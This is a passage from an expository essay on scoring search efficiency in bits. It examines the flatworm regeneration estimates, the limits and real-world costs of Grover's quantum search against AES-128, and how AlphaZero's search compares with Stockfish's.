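| Genes that must change | Possible sets | K |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.6 × 10⁶ | 0.1 |
| 3 | 3.3 × 10⁹ | 3.0 |
| 5 | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 8.6 |
| 10 | 5.6 × 10²⁷ | 21.3 |
| 20 | 1.6 × 10⁵⁰ | 43.7 |

If two genes were enough, the stem cells could blindly try most of the possible pairs in 37 days, so the worm would not clearly do better than chance.

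Chis-Ciure and Levin call K ≈ 21 a minimum. They argue that the real space is larger, because the experiment probably missed some relevant genes and because cells also regulate proteins after making them. They also let blind search use all 100,000 stem cells at once. (This last point is only fair, since the worm has them too.)

A larger search space doesn't necessarily make the problem harder, though. Adding a thousand switches that have no effect on barium tolerance would greatly increase the number of possible settings, but the number that work would grow by the same factor, so blind search would succeed just as often. The difficulty depends on the share of combinations that work. In the flatworm calculation, this share has to be less than about one in three million for K to be above zero, and about one in 10²⁷ for K to be 21. The paper gives no evidence about the share, so it hasn't shown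 that its estimate is conservative.

Measuring the share directly would be hard. Even if biologists tested a million random combinations and none worked, they would not have shown that K is above zero.

The blind searcher in this example may also break the paper's rule that it must use the same moves as the agent. It can change any ten genes independently, but real cells usually can't, because one regulatory gene often controls many others. Even a cell that responded at random would tend to change genes in groups. Treating every set of ten genes as equally likely is therefore an assumption about biology, so the objection to uniform distributions in the dispute over active information applies here too.

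### Trial and error with feedback

A later paper co-authored by Levin, *Remapping and navigation of an embedding space via error minimization* (Hartl, Pio-Lopez and colleagues, 2026), argues that flatworms don't have enough time to solve the barium problem by trial and error, so their cells must use some kind of heuristic. Because flatworms don't encounter barium in the wild, the researchers take the result as a sign that cells have general problem-solving abilities.

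The calculation does make blind trial and error implausible if many genes have to change together and few combinations work. But trial and error can be much faster if partial success helps. Suppose each of the ten changes makes a cell slightly more tolerant on its own. The 100,000 stem cells could test all 2,700 single changes in one round, with about 37 cells for each, and pass the best change on to the next round. After ten rounds, or 12.5 days, they would have all ten. This crude procedure would have a K of 21.7, slightly higher than the worm's.

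Another possibility is that the worms inherited their response. Flatworms may never have encountered barium, but their ancestors must have encountered other disturbances to their cells' salt balance, and a general response to those might also work against barium. In that case, evolution did much of the searching in advance, and the worm is like the man who already knows the password. K would still be high, because it covers only the 37 days.

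### What individual worms do

No critic seems to have published a reply to Chis-Ciure and Levin yet. The most useful follow-up comes from Levin's own laboratory, which repeated the barium experiment with individual worms. The 2019 study had pooled its worms before measuring gene activity, so it couldn't show whether different worms found different solutions.

Kapsetaki, Landsberger and Levin (2026), in *Transcriptional Profiling of Planarian Regeneration Habituating to Physiological Stressor*, housed worms individually, 50 in barium and 35 in ordinary water. After 23 days they compared 12 worms that had regrown their heads in barium with six intact worms from the ordinary water. They also examined six worms that had grown from tail pieces in ordinary water to separate the effects of barium from those of regeneration, a control the 2019 study lacked.

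Only 132 genes differed between the barium worms and the intact ones. Ten genes can be chosen from 132 in about 3 × 10¹⁴ ways, and using this number in the original formula lowers K from 21 to 8. Leaving out the 42 genes that had also changed in the worms that grew from tails lowers K further, to about 6.

Kapsetaki and colleagues measured whole worms instead of heads, which could hide changes limited to the head, and they used different thresholds for counting a gene as changed. These figures therefore don't correct the original estimate. But K falls by 13, a factor of ten trillion, when biologists measure the same response another way, which makes it too unstable to describe the worm.

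The individual worms provide better evidence that the search isn't blind. Ten of the 12 had similar gene activity, and the other two formed a possible second group, which Kapsetaki and colleagues treat as suggestive because it is so small. If many combinations worked, 12 worms searching blindly would probably find 12 different ones. If only a few worked, the worms would almost never find one in time. Blind search is a poor explanation in either case, and this argument doesn't require counting the possible combinations. However, it can't distinguish problem solving from a fixed reflex, because worms with the same reflex would also show similar gene activity.

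In a separate experiment, Kapsetaki and colleagues found that worms living alone and worms living in groups of 30 differed consistently in only two transcripts (the RNA copies that cells make from genes). This suggests that the worms don't need to share solutions, so the baseline can reasonably count only a single worm's cells. Some of the worms in barium died, and a proper average of search effort would have to include those failures.

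### Comparing an amoeba with a flatworm

Chis-Ciure and Levin want to place amoebas, flatworms and vertebrate brains on the same scale. In their paper, the flatworm scores 19 powers of ten higher than the amoeba. But they counted the amoeba's possibilities as positions in space and the flatworm's as combinations of genes, and the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of positions.

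The amoeba can easily be made to score higher than the flatworm. An amoeba that advances 3 micrometres at a time needs about 33 steps to travel 100 micrometres. If each step can go in one of eight directions, there are about 6 × 10²⁹ possible sequences of steps. If only one sequence counts as a success, just as only one set of genes counts for the flatworm, and the amoeba gets it right on the first attempt, its K is about 30, well above the flatworm's 21. This is an unreasonable way to score an amoeba, since many slightly different routes would also reach the target, but the flatworm calculation makes the same kind of assumption about genes.

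The paper acknowledges that the baseline is a problem, because K is "only as good as the null model", the random process used for comparison. Its example is a small brain circuit with 10,000 neurons and a million connections. A random walk could move through connection strengths, firing rates or whole sequences of electrical spikes, and each choice would give a different K.

They also anticipate the complaint that organisms obviously beat blind search and that the mathematics adds little. They answer that K turns a vague claim into one that people can calculate, compare and refute. In their view, its merit is that researchers must state their assumptions and show how much each one matters. The flatworm estimate supports them on this point, because anyone can replace ten genes with five and see the result, but it is much less persuasive as a measurement of a flatworm's intelligence.

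Comparing similar organisms on the same task is safer because the baseline cancels out. If a mutant amoeba takes 400 seconds to cross a gap that a normal one crosses in 100, its K is 0.6 lower whatever random walk the researcher chooses as the baseline. In that case, though, the researcher could make the same comparison from the crossing times alone.

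## Grover's algorithm: two bits for each doubling

The gain from extra effort in blind search depends on the kind of computer used. In 1996 Lov Grover, a computer scientist at Bell Labs, published a search method for quantum computers that gains two bits each time its running time doubles, compared with one bit for blind search on an ordinary computer. It needs only a way to test candidates. To find one item among 2^20, or about a million, it runs the test roughly 804 times, while exhaustive search needs 524,288 tries on average.

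### How the algorithm works

An ordinary computer tests one candidate at a time. A quantum computer can work on a superposition of all the candidates, in which each has a number called its amplitude. Measuring the superposition gives just one candidate, and the chance of getting a particular one is the square of its amplitude. Amplitudes can be negative, and although the sign doesn't affect these chances, it makes the algorithm possible.

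Grover's algorithm starts by giving all N candidates the same amplitude, 1/√N. It then repeats a round of two steps:

1. It runs the test on the whole superposition and reverses the sign of any candidate that passes.
2. It reflects every amplitude about the mean. If the mean is *m*, an amplitude *a* becomes 2*m* − *a*.

With four candidates, each amplitude starts at 1/2. The first step changes the right candidate's amplitude to −1/2, which lowers the mean to 1/4. The reflection then changes the three wrong candidates' amplitudes from 1/2 to 0 and the right one's from −1/2 to 1, so a measurement after one round is certain to find the right candidate.

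The computer can reverse the sign of the right candidate without anyone knowing which one it is. In a search for a secret key, it encrypts a known message with every key in the superposition and reverses the sign of any key that produces the known ciphertext.

Larger searches take more rounds. The right candidate's amplitude is about 3/√N after one round and 5/√N after two, so it grows by about 2/√N each time. Because the chance of success is the square of the amplitude, it grows much faster. If sin *θ* = 1/√N, then

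chance of success after *k* rounds = sin²((2*k* + 1)*θ*)

After *k* rounds, Grover's algorithm has a chance of success of about 4*k*²/N, as long as that chance is small and *k* is more than a few rounds. Blind search on an ordinary computer has a chance of *k*/N after *k* tries. Doubling *k* therefore doubles the chance for blind search and quadruples it for Grover's algorithm, so with twice as many rounds the quantum searcher can look for a key two bits longer with the same chance of success.

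The figures for 2^20 candidates are as follows, counting each round as one try because it runs the test once:

| Tries | Chance for blind search | Chance for Grover's algorithm | Bits beyond blind search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.005% | 0.97% | 7.7 |
| 100 | 0.010% | 3.8% | 8.6 |
| 200 | 0.019% | 14.6% | 9.6 |
| 400 | 0.038% | 49.7% | 10.3 |
| 804 | 0.077% | over 99.999% | 10.3 |

Running past the peak lowers the chance of success, which after 1,608 rounds is about one in 11 billion, far worse than a single random guess. The last rounds before the peak add little, as Zalka (1999) points out in *Grover's quantum searching algorithm is optimal*. Stopping after about 596 rounds gives an 84% chance of success. If the search restarts after each failure, it takes about 706 rounds on average, 12% fewer than running to the peak.

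### Why no black-box method does better

If a quantum computer tests all N candidates in superposition and someone then measures the result, the chance of finding the right one is 1/N, the same as for one ordinary guess. *Strengths and Weaknesses of Quantum Computing* (Bennett, Bernstein and colleagues, 1996) explains that this is the problem with the common description of a quantum computer as trying every answer at once, which makes 804 rounds sound slow.

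They also prove a limit that applies to any quantum method on a black-box problem. The proof compares two runs of the same algorithm, one with a box that accepts only candidate *y* and one with a box that rejects everything. The algorithm can find *y* only if the two runs end in clearly different states. Each test can push the states apart by at most twice the amplitude that *y* has at that moment in the second run. The box in that run gives no information about *y*, and the squares of all the amplitudes add up to 1, so a typical candidate has an amplitude of at most about 1/√N. After *k* tests the two states are therefore at most about 2*k*/√N apart, and the chance of success can't be much more than the square of this distance, 4*k*²/N.

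An algorithm could give some candidates larger amplitudes, but the others would then have smaller ones, so it would do no better on average.

Bennett and colleagues left open the possibility of a modest improvement on Grover's algorithm. Zalka ruled this out by proving that the algorithm has the highest possible chance of success for any number of tests up to about (π/4)√N, at which point it is almost certain to succeed.

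The limit applies only to algorithms that treat the problem as a black box, testing candidate answers without using the problem's structure. Shor's algorithm, the quantum method that threatens many public-key systems, gains far more than two bits per doubling because it uses the mathematical structure of problems such as factoring.

### Finding the best item

Grover's algorithm finds a candidate that passes a test, but many searches are for the best candidate. To find the best, the algorithm in Dürr and Høyer's *A quantum algorithm for finding the minimum* (1996) starts with a random item as its threshold. It then uses a version of Grover's algorithm to find a random item that beats the threshold, makes that item the new threshold, and repeats these two steps until a time limit runs out.

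The *r*-th best item has a 1/*r* chance of ever becoming the threshold. The average number of thresholds is therefore the harmonic number H_N, the same sum that gives blind search's score on hashes. For a million items, it is about 14. Early improvements are quick because many items beat the threshold, while the last few take most of the time.

Dürr and Høyer's algorithm has at least an even chance of finding the best of N items within 22.5√N + 1.4(log₂ N)² steps. For 2^20 items, this is about 23,600 steps, while exhaustive search needs 524,288 tries for the same chance. The guaranteed lead is therefore about 4.5 bits, and the actual lead is probably larger because the proof uses cautious estimates at several points.

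A searcher without enough time for the whole space can run this method on a random sample. Doubling the time allows a sample about four times as large, and the best item in it is two bits better on average. The two-bit rule therefore applies to graded problems as well as to keys.

### More time or more machines

On ordinary computers it makes no difference whether someone doubles the running time or the number of machines. It makes a large difference for quantum search:

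| Change | Ordinary computers | Quantum computers |
|---|---|---|
| Run twice as long | 1 more bit | 2 more bits |
| Use twice as many machines for the same time | 1 more bit | 1 more bit |
| Finish the same search in half the time | 2 times as many machines | 4 times as many machines |

Two quantum computers can split the candidates between them, so together they can search a space twice as large in the same time. Zalka proved that they can't do significantly better, even if they share quantum states. *Asymptotic bounds on quantum partial search algorithm and its applications* (2026) describes a scheme that improves on one standard way of dividing the work, but the gain becomes negligible in large searches.

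If S quantum machines run for T rounds each, together they can search about S(4T/π)² candidates with ST tests. Exhaustive search needs half as many tests as there are candidates, so the quantum machines need fewer tests by a factor of about 0.8T. This factor depends only on how long each machine can run without interruption, and not on the number of machines.

Bitcoin miners, for example, have only about ten minutes before someone finds the next block and everyone has to start again. With 79 bits per block, a single quantum computer would need about 620 billion rounds in that time, or one every nanosecond. If each round instead took a millisecond, enough for a thousand one-microsecond operations, the computer would match an ordinary machine that computes 2.4 billion hashes a second. The Bitcoin network computes more than 400 billion times as many. *Kardashev scale Quantum Computing for Bitcoin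 Mining* (2026) similarly warns that the formula looks simple but the physical requirements do not.

### AES-128 with a deadline

Grover's algorithm needs about 2^64 rounds to find a 128-bit key, so people often say that quantum computers halve the effective length of a key. But the rounds have to run one after another, and few attackers can wait that long.

Sarah D. and Peter C. of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre calculated how many machines an attacker would need to finish sooner. D. and C. (2024), in *On the practical cost of Grover for AES key recovery*, assume a quantum circuit for AES-128 that takes 731 steps, with 200 nanoseconds per step. Their figures give the following:

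| Longest run | Machines needed | Bits saved over exhaustive search, counting AES tests |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 days | 91 billion billion | 30 |
| 1.8 years | 1.4 million billion | 38 |
| 457 years | 21 billion | 46 |
| 117,000 years | 320,000 | 54 |
| 69 million years | 1 | 63 |

Grover's algorithm reaches its 63-bit advantage only after the computer has run for 69 million years. If the computer loses its quantum state before then, the search has to start over.

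Liao and Luo (2025) designed a much more compact circuit in *Quantum Circuit Synthesis for AES with Low DW-cost*. Cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda used it in *Quantum Computers Are Not a Threat to 128-bit Symmetric Keys* (April 2026) to estimate what the attack would require. Allowing one microsecond per operation and a running time of ten years, he finds that the attacker needs about 140 trillion quantum computers. He adds that the size of the circuit accounts for only 17 of the 104.5 bits of total effort, so the attack would be far from feasible even with a perfect circuit.

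If the Bitcoin network could test keys as fast as it computes hashes, an attacker would need about 520 million such networks to find a 128-bit key in ten years. On Valsorda's assumptions, about 270,000 error-free quantum computers would match one Bitcoin network at this task.

NIST, the American standards institute, includes the deadline in its security categories by limiting an attack's depth, the number of operations that happen one after another. Its *Security (Evaluation Criteria)* suggests limits from 2^40 operations, about a year on currently envisaged quantum computers, to 2^96, about a thousand years on hypothetical machines built from single atoms. It estimates that breaking AES-128 would take 2^170 quantum operations divided by the depth limit, or 2^143 operations on ordinary computers.

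In *Quantum Analysis of AES* (2025), Jang, Baksi and colleagues built 78 versions of the attack on the three AES key lengths. Their best result for AES-128 lowers the figure from 2^170 to about 2^156.3, according to *Quantum-Aware Key Rank for Side-Channel Attacks evaluation* (2026).

These totals still treat a quantum operation as if it cost the same as an ordinary one. NIST says a quantum operation could cost billions or trillions of times as much on the machines now envisaged. With the newer figure, the attacker's saving over exhaustive search is:

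| Depth limit | Equal cost per operation | Quantum a billion times dearer | Quantum a trillion times dearer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2^40 | 26.7 bits | −3.2 bits | −13.1 bits |
| 2^64 | 50.7 bits | 20.8 bits | 10.9 bits |

At the lower depth limit, an attacker would do better to spend the money on ordinary computers. At the higher limit, quantum search still beats them at any of these prices, but a run of that depth takes 117,000 years at 200 nanoseconds per step. NIST also warns that the price difference may shrink.

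NIST still approves AES-128, though several agencies recommend AES-256 for data that must stay secret for a long time, according to *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026). An organization that wants a large security margin may reasonably choose AES-256, but the claim that Grover's algorithm halves a key's security is a misleading guide to how much work a real attack would take.

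### What error correction costs

Quantum hardware makes frequent errors, so a long computation has to spread each reliable unit of memory, called a logical qubit, over many physical ones. In one of D. and C.'s scenarios, with one error in 10,000 operations and a limit of about two years, each logical qubit needs 449 physical qubits. They estimate that error correction adds 6 to 10 bits to the effort of attacking AES.

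Each test also takes more computation on a quantum computer. Leftover intermediate results stop the amplitudes from combining properly, and the computer can't simply erase them, so it has to undo the calculation after every test. *The Cost of a Real Grover Oracle* (2026) follows a search for Minecraft world seeds, the numbers from which the game generates its maps, from software to quantum hardware. It finds overhead that counting only the tests misses.

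Grover's algorithm gives a quadratic speed-up, which reduces the number of tests to roughly its square root. In *Focus beyond quadratic speedups for error-corrected quantum advantage*, Babbush and colleagues (2021) concluded that quadratic speed-ups had poor prospects with the error correction of the time, even under several assumptions that favoured the quantum computer. Quartic speed-ups, which reduce the number of tests to roughly its fourth root, looked much better.

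A rough calculation shows why. Suppose a quantum test takes a millisecond and an ordinary processor needs 5 nanoseconds, which makes the quantum computer 200,000 times slower per test. Since Grover's algorithm saves a factor of 0.8T after T rounds, it overtakes a single processor after about 250,000 rounds, or four minutes. But it needs nearly eight years to overtake a million processors, because the work is easy to divide among them. With a quartic speed-up, the same quantum computer would overtake the million processors in about six seconds. A quartic speed-up is impossible for black-box search, so an algorithm would have to exploit the structure of a particular problem to achieve it.

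Later estimates have not changed this conclusion much. *Quantum algorithm for credit valuation adjustments* (2021), a study of a calculation used in banking, gave a less pessimistic estimate because it used better circuits, but it also found that a quadratic speed-up helps only on very large problems. A recent textbook, *Understanding Quantum Information and Computation* (2025), predicts that the speed of ordinary computers will cancel out Grover's advantage on any search that is feasible in the near future.

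Error correction can't be skipped, because *The Complexity of NISQ* (2022) proves that quantum computers with a fixed rate of uncorrected errors have no quadratic speed-up on black-box search.

### Opening the black box

Stoudenmire and Waintal (2023) made a more fundamental objection in *Grover's Algorithm Offers No Quantum Advantage*. Grover's algorithm treats the test as a black box, but someone has to build the test as a circuit before a quantum computer can run it. An ordinary computer can then analyze the same circuit.

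Their method simulates the circuit on an ordinary computer. After the first sign reversal, the superposition is very simple, because every candidate has the same amplitude except the right one, whose amplitude has the opposite sign. An ordinary computer that could calculate this state in compressed form could read off the answer without running every round. The method needs far fewer runs of the test than Grover's algorithm, but each run is a simulation, which can be extremely slow if the circuit is complicated.

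Scott Aaronson, a theorist of quantum computing, replied with a blog post, *Of course Grover's algorithm offers a quantum advantage!*. Waintal answered that anyone claiming an advantage should first prove that the circuit is hard to simulate. He also argued that any quantum advantage on very large problems would appear only after tens of millions of years. In *Xavier Waintal responds (tl;dr Grover is still quadratically faster)*, Aaronson replied that this was really an objection to complexity theory as a whole, which studies how the resources needed to solve a problem grow with its size.

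The later version of the article, more mildly titled *Opening the Black Box Inside Grover's Algorithm* (2023), concedes that Grover's algorithm would still be faster on some sufficiently large problems. That concession seems necessary, because cryptographers have studied the inside of AES for decades, and their best ordinary attacks on a single unknown AES-128 key save only about two bits.

But Stoudenmire and Waintal are right that exhaustive search is often the wrong baseline for Grover's algorithm. The algorithm searches blindly, so a method that uses a modest amount of knowledge about the problem can beat it. On the lock with four dials that click, Grover's algorithm would need about 78 rounds to find the combination, while the thief who listens needs at most 40 tries. With eight dials, it would need about 7,850 rounds and the thief at most 80 tries. The substitution ciphers in newspaper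 puzzles have 2^88 keys, so Grover's algorithm would need about 14 trillion rounds to solve one, yet people solve them by hand.

### Should the zero point follow the hardware?

If blind search on an ordinary computer is the zero point, a quantum computer running Grover's algorithm scores about half as many bits as the problem has. On AES-128, it scores 63 bits, counting only tests, even though it uses no knowledge of AES except how to run it. The best ordinary attacks, which cryptographers found after years of study, score about two bits.

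One could argue that the quantum computer deserves its score, because it reaches the result with fewer tests, which is what the score is supposed to measure. Its lead depends on a clever algorithm that nobody had found before 1996, not just on the hardware. The same machine would score zero if it measured the superposition after every test.

The insight was Grover's, however, and later users can apply his algorithm to any search problem without any insight of their own. A fair zero point also has to be a well-optimized blind search, as in the comparisons between attacks on AES and brute force. On an ideal quantum computer, that search is Grover's algorithm, since Zalka proved that no method can beat it without using the problem's internal structure. A measure of how well a searcher understands a problem should therefore use Grover's algorithm as its zero point.

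Using the ordinary zero point for a quantum searcher also changes what a positive score means. On ordinary computers, the no-free-lunch theorem means that a lead shows that the searcher's assumptions fit the problem. Quantum search has a lead even when one averages over all possible problems, at least in large spaces. It is also an exception to Dembski and Marks's conclusion that a search can beat the baseline only if it contains accurate information about the problem. After 100 rounds on a million candidates, Grover's algorithm has 8.6 bits of active information compared with 100 ordinary tries, and it has no information about where the target is. (Chess programs also get roughly a square-root saving from a technique called alpha-beta search, but they get it from the structure of the game.)

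The ordinary zero point is still better for other purposes. A bank checking whether its keys are safe needs to know how much an attacker can do, regardless of whether the attacker's advantage comes from insight or equipment. A fixed zero point also makes it possible to compare searchers from different decades.

When the score compares effort at equal results, moving the zero point to Grover's algorithm also halves the number of bits that knowledge is worth if it narrows the search. On the lock with five wheels, knowing that every digit is even leaves 3,125 of the 100,000 combinations. This makes the search 32 times faster on an ordinary computer, which is worth 5 bits. If both searchers use Grover's algorithm, the same knowledge reduces the number of rounds from 248 to 44, which is worth only 2.5 bits.

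Comparing chances at equal effort avoids this. After eight rounds, the searcher who knows about the even digits has a 9.0% chance of success, and the one who doesn't has a 0.29% chance. The ratio is about 31, or nearly 5 bits, the same as on ordinary computers. The equal-effort score is therefore better for comparing knowledge across different kinds of hardware, as long as there are few enough rounds that neither searcher is almost certain to succeed.

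If the zero point depends on the hardware, the hardware has to be specified precisely, because not every quantum computer can get the full speed-up from Grover's algorithm. Machines with uncorrected errors have no quadratic advantage. *The Space Just Above One Clean Qubit* (2024) proves that a restricted type of quantum computer can't achieve this speed-up, though it can achieve many of the other known quantum speed-ups. Even for ideal machines, the baseline depends on how the tests are divided among them as well as on the total number of tests. If S machines each run for T rounds, the baseline is about log₂ S + 2 log₂ T + 0.7 bits. A million tests therefore give a baseline of about 40.6 bits if one machine runs them all in sequence, but only about 30.6 bits if a thousand machines split them evenly.

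## Chess engines: AlphaZero and Stockfish

In 2018 DeepMind published a match in which its program AlphaZero beat Stockfish, one of the world's strongest chess programs, while examining a thousandth as many positions. That factor of a thousand, about 10 bits, does not measure how much understanding improves on brute force, because Stockfish is far from a blind searcher and AlphaZero does much more computation on each position.

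### The match and its rehearsal

*A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2018) reports that AlphaZero played 1,000 games against Stockfish, winning 155, losing 6 and drawing 839. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second, and Stockfish about 60 million. Stockfish ran on 44 processor cores, as it had when it won the 2016 Top Chess Engine Championship. AlphaZero also had 44 cores, plus four TPUs, which are chips Google designed for neural networks.

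An earlier preprint, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), described a shorter match with rather different figures.

| | 2017 preprint | 2018 article |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 100 | 1,000 |
| AlphaZero's wins, draws and losses | 28, 72, 0 | 155, 839, 6 |
| AlphaZero's positions per second | 80,000 | 60,000 |
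| Stockfish's positions per second | 70 million | 60 million |
| Time allowed | 1 minute per move | 3 hours per game, plus 15 seconds per move |
| Stockfish's processors | 64 threads | 44 cores |
| Stockfish's memory for analysed positions | 1 GB | 32 GB |

The 2017 match conditions drew a lot of criticism. Doggers's *AlphaZero Chess* (2017) printed a comment from Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors. Romstad said that a fixed minute per move wasted his team's work on making Stockfish spend extra time at critical moments. He added that DeepMind had used a year-old version, with too little memory and more threads than anyone had properly tested. The Register's *Checkmate* (2017) quoted another critic who found the time limit odd. The Register added that the conditions seemed awfully convenient for DeepMind, and that outsiders couldn't check the claims because the company had not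 released its code.

The longer match addressed most of the complaints about conditions. Romstad had expected many more draws under normal conditions, and the share of draws rose from 72% to 84%, but AlphaZero still won clearly. In further matches, it also beat a newer development version of Stockfish and a version with a strong book of prepared openings. According to *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match* (2018), a news report on Chess.com, the prepared openings helped Stockfish win a substantial number of games with the white pieces, though not enough to win the match.

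The most useful experiment for comparing how well AlphaZero and Stockfish search gave AlphaZero less time. AlphaZero still won with a tenth of Stockfish's time, and Stockfish outperformed it only when given thirty times as much time as AlphaZero.

### How Stockfish skips most of the tree

A Bitcoin miner can check immediately how good a hash is, but a chess program has to judge a move by considering the opponent's possible replies, its own answers to those replies, and so on. It follows this tree of possibilities for some number of turns (a turn is one move by one player), then applies an evaluation function, a formula that estimates who is ahead. It then works backwards, assuming that each player would choose the move that is best for them.

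A chess position has about 35 legal moves on average. A full search eight turns deep must therefore evaluate 35⁸, or 2.25 trillion, final positions, which programmers call leaves.

Alpha-beta pruning gets the same answer with much less work. Suppose White has three possible moves and Black has three replies to each. The replies to White's first move lead to positions worth 3, 5 and 6 points to White. Black would choose the 3, so the first move is worth 3. The program then turns to White's second move, and the first reply it checks leads to a position worth 1. It can drop the second move without checking the other two replies, because Black can hold White to 1, which is less than the 3 White gets from the first move. If the first reply to the third move leads to a position worth 2, the program drops that move too, having evaluated five positions instead of nine.

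The saving depends on checking good moves first. If the program had started with White's worst move and left Black's best reply until last each time, it would have had to evaluate all nine.

With perfect ordering, *b* moves per turn and a depth of *n* turns, the number of leaves is

*b*^⌈*n*/2⌉ + *b*^⌊*n*/2⌋ − 1

where the brackets mean rounding *n*/2 up and down. Chessprogramming wiki's *Alpha Beta* credits this result to Levin in 1961. Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore later published the analysis that Netlib's *Analysis of Alpha-Beta Pruning* calls the standard source.

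The exponent halves because the program needs only two proofs, and each branches on only half of the turns. To prove that White can get at least a certain value, it needs one good white move at each of White's turns but must check every black reply. To prove that White can't get more, it needs one good black reply each time but must check every white move. The two proofs share a single leaf, at the end of best play by both sides, and the −1 keeps it from being counted twice.

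For eight turns with 35 moves per turn, the formula gives 35⁴ + 35⁴ − 1, or about 3.0 million leaves. That is 750,000 times fewer than full search, a saving of 19.5 bits with no loss of accuracy. The work falls to roughly its square root, as with Grover's algorithm. A full search limited to 3 million leaves would reach little more than four turns ahead.

Real programs order their moves almost perfectly. Programmers have reported search trees within 50% of the smallest possible size, a loss of at most 0.6 bits. The programs do this partly by searching to a shallow depth first, then using the results to order the moves for a deeper search. They also try captures of valuable pieces early, along with moves that worked well in similar positions.

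On a rough estimate, recognizing good moves and searching them first accounts for about 8 of the 19.5 bits saved, and the logic of the two proofs accounts for the rest. The estimate comes from early simulations that used trees with random values at the leaves, so that no ordering could be better than any other. They suggested that alpha-beta then behaves as if each turn had about *b*^0.72 moves, which is 13 instead of 35. Over eight turns, that would save roughly 11 or 12 bits without good ordering.

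Stockfish goes well beyond alpha-beta, using shortcuts that can go wrong. One of them, null-move pruning, tests what would happen if a player passed instead of moving. If the position is still excellent for that player, a real move would presumably be even better, so Stockfish cuts the branch short. This fails in the rare positions where every legal move does harm. Stockfish also searches unpromising moves less deeply and forcing moves, such as checks, more deeply. It stores positions it has already analysed in case it reaches them again by another route.

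One part of Stockfish, its endgame tables, comes from exhaustive search. Programmers worked backwards from every possible ending with up to six pieces, and sometimes seven, and stored the best move for each position. They did this before the game, so Stockfish only has to look up the answer during play.

### How AlphaZero chooses

AlphaZero uses a neural network to choose which moves to search. Given a position, the network produces a probability for each legal move and an estimate of how the game will end. AlphaZero trained the network by playing against itself, starting with random moves and only the rules of the game.

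The network guides a method called Monte Carlo tree search. AlphaZero repeats the following steps many times before each move:

1. It starts from the current position and goes down the tree. At each position it prefers moves that have a high probability according to the network, that have led to good results so far, and that it has not yet tried often.
2. When it reaches a position it has not examined before, the network evaluates it.
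3. It updates the average result of every move on the way down.

When the time is up, AlphaZero plays the move it has tried most often in its search. This can differ from the move it favored early on. In one position from the match, for example, it first favored advancing its c-pawn, but after more simulations it advanced the d-pawn.

The two engines also combine evaluations differently. Stockfish's alpha-beta search takes the best value at each turn, while AlphaZero averages the values. Silver and colleagues argued in the preprint that this difference matters when a neural network evaluates positions, because it sometimes makes large errors. Averaging tends to cancel those errors, but picking the best value carries the biggest ones to the top of the tree. A blind searcher finds a low hash in the same way, by keeping the most extreme of many random results. If a program picks the highest-rated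 of 1,000 equally good positions, and the errors in its estimates follow a bell curve, the chosen position will look about 3.2 standard deviations better than it is.

They suggested this as a reason why earlier alpha-beta programs with neural networks could not compete with programs that used fast handcrafted evaluation. The explanation was sensible in 2017, but programmers later got around the difficulty in Stockfish itself.

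### Ten bits between two searchers

The 10 bits in the match figures measure the distance between AlphaZero and Stockfish, which are both strong searchers. They don't measure how far either one is above blind search.

The natural zero point for chess is a full search to a fixed depth with the same evaluation function as the engine being measured. At 60 million positions a second, a full search could look six turns ahead in one minute, while alpha-beta with perfect ordering could look twelve turns ahead. A full search would need about 1,800 years to look that far. Stockfish is therefore roughly 30 bits above the baseline after a minute, before counting its riskier shortcuts. Each extra pair of turns adds another 5 bits, so the lead grows with the time allowed.

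This zero point favors blind search because an evaluation function already contains a great deal of chess knowledge. Stockfish's function in 2018 included pawn structure, king safety and many other features that its programmers had learned about from strong players. A searcher that knew only the rules would have to follow each line to the end of the game. If a game lasts 80 turns with 35 choices at each, there are about 3 × 10¹²³ lines, or about 410 bits. The zero point can therefore move by hundreds of bits depending on whether blind search uses the evaluation function, and the rules of chess don't settle whether it should.

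Comparing the two engines with each other avoids the problem, because any zero point they share cancels out. A score based on effort should compare the effort each engine needs to play equally well. AlphaZero won the match while examining a thousandth as many positions as Stockfish, so that ratio understates its lead. In the games with unequal time, the engines were level when Stockfish had between ten and thirty times as much time, so it examined 10,000 to 30,000 times as many positions. That puts AlphaZero 13 to 15 bits ahead.

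In shogi (Japanese chess), the gap was slightly larger. AlphaZero won 46% of its games against the champion program Elmo with a hundredth of the time, while Elmo examined about 40,000 times as many positions. If we treat a 46% win rate as roughly even, AlphaZero's lead is 15 bits.

### Positions or operations?

The two engines do very different amounts of work per position. The Chessprogramming wiki's *AlphaZero* gives the network's layout and the speed of Stockfish's processors, which is enough to estimate the difference.

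Most of AlphaZero's computation takes place in 38 similar layers. Each layer applies 256 filters to the three-by-three patch around each of the 64 squares, and each square in a patch has 256 numbers. That takes about 38 million multiplications (256 × 9 × 256 × 64), each followed by an addition. With the smaller layers at either end, the network needs about 1.5 billion of these multiply-and-add steps per position. At 60,000 positions a second, that comes to about 90 trillion steps a second.

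Stockfish ran on 44 cores, each at 2.2 billion cycles a second. That is about 97 billion cycles a second in total, or about 1,600 per position. If a core carries out one operation per cycle, AlphaZero did about 930 times as much arithmetic as Stockfish. Cores can often do several simple operations at once, and at three per cycle the factor falls to about 310.

The thousandfold gap therefore doesn't just shrink, it reverses. At equal time, AlphaZero examined 1,000 times fewer positions but performed hundreds of times more operations. Adjusting for the games with unequal time gives the effort each engine needed to play equally well:

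| Unit of effort | AlphaZero's effort compared with Stockfish's | AlphaZero's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Positions examined | 10,000 to 30,000 times less | 13 to 15 bits |
| Time on its own hardware | 10 to 30 times less | 3 to 5 bits |
| Arithmetic operations | 10 to 90 times more | −3 to −7 bits |

The last row is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. An operation in the network is usually a multiplication of two small numbers on a chip that does nothing else, while Stockfish's operations include comparing, branching and fetching data from memory. The estimate also excludes the work done on AlphaZero's ordinary processor cores. But only an error of at least a factor of ten would change the sign.

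None of these figures includes the cost of training AlphaZero, which took nine hours and more than 5,000 chips.

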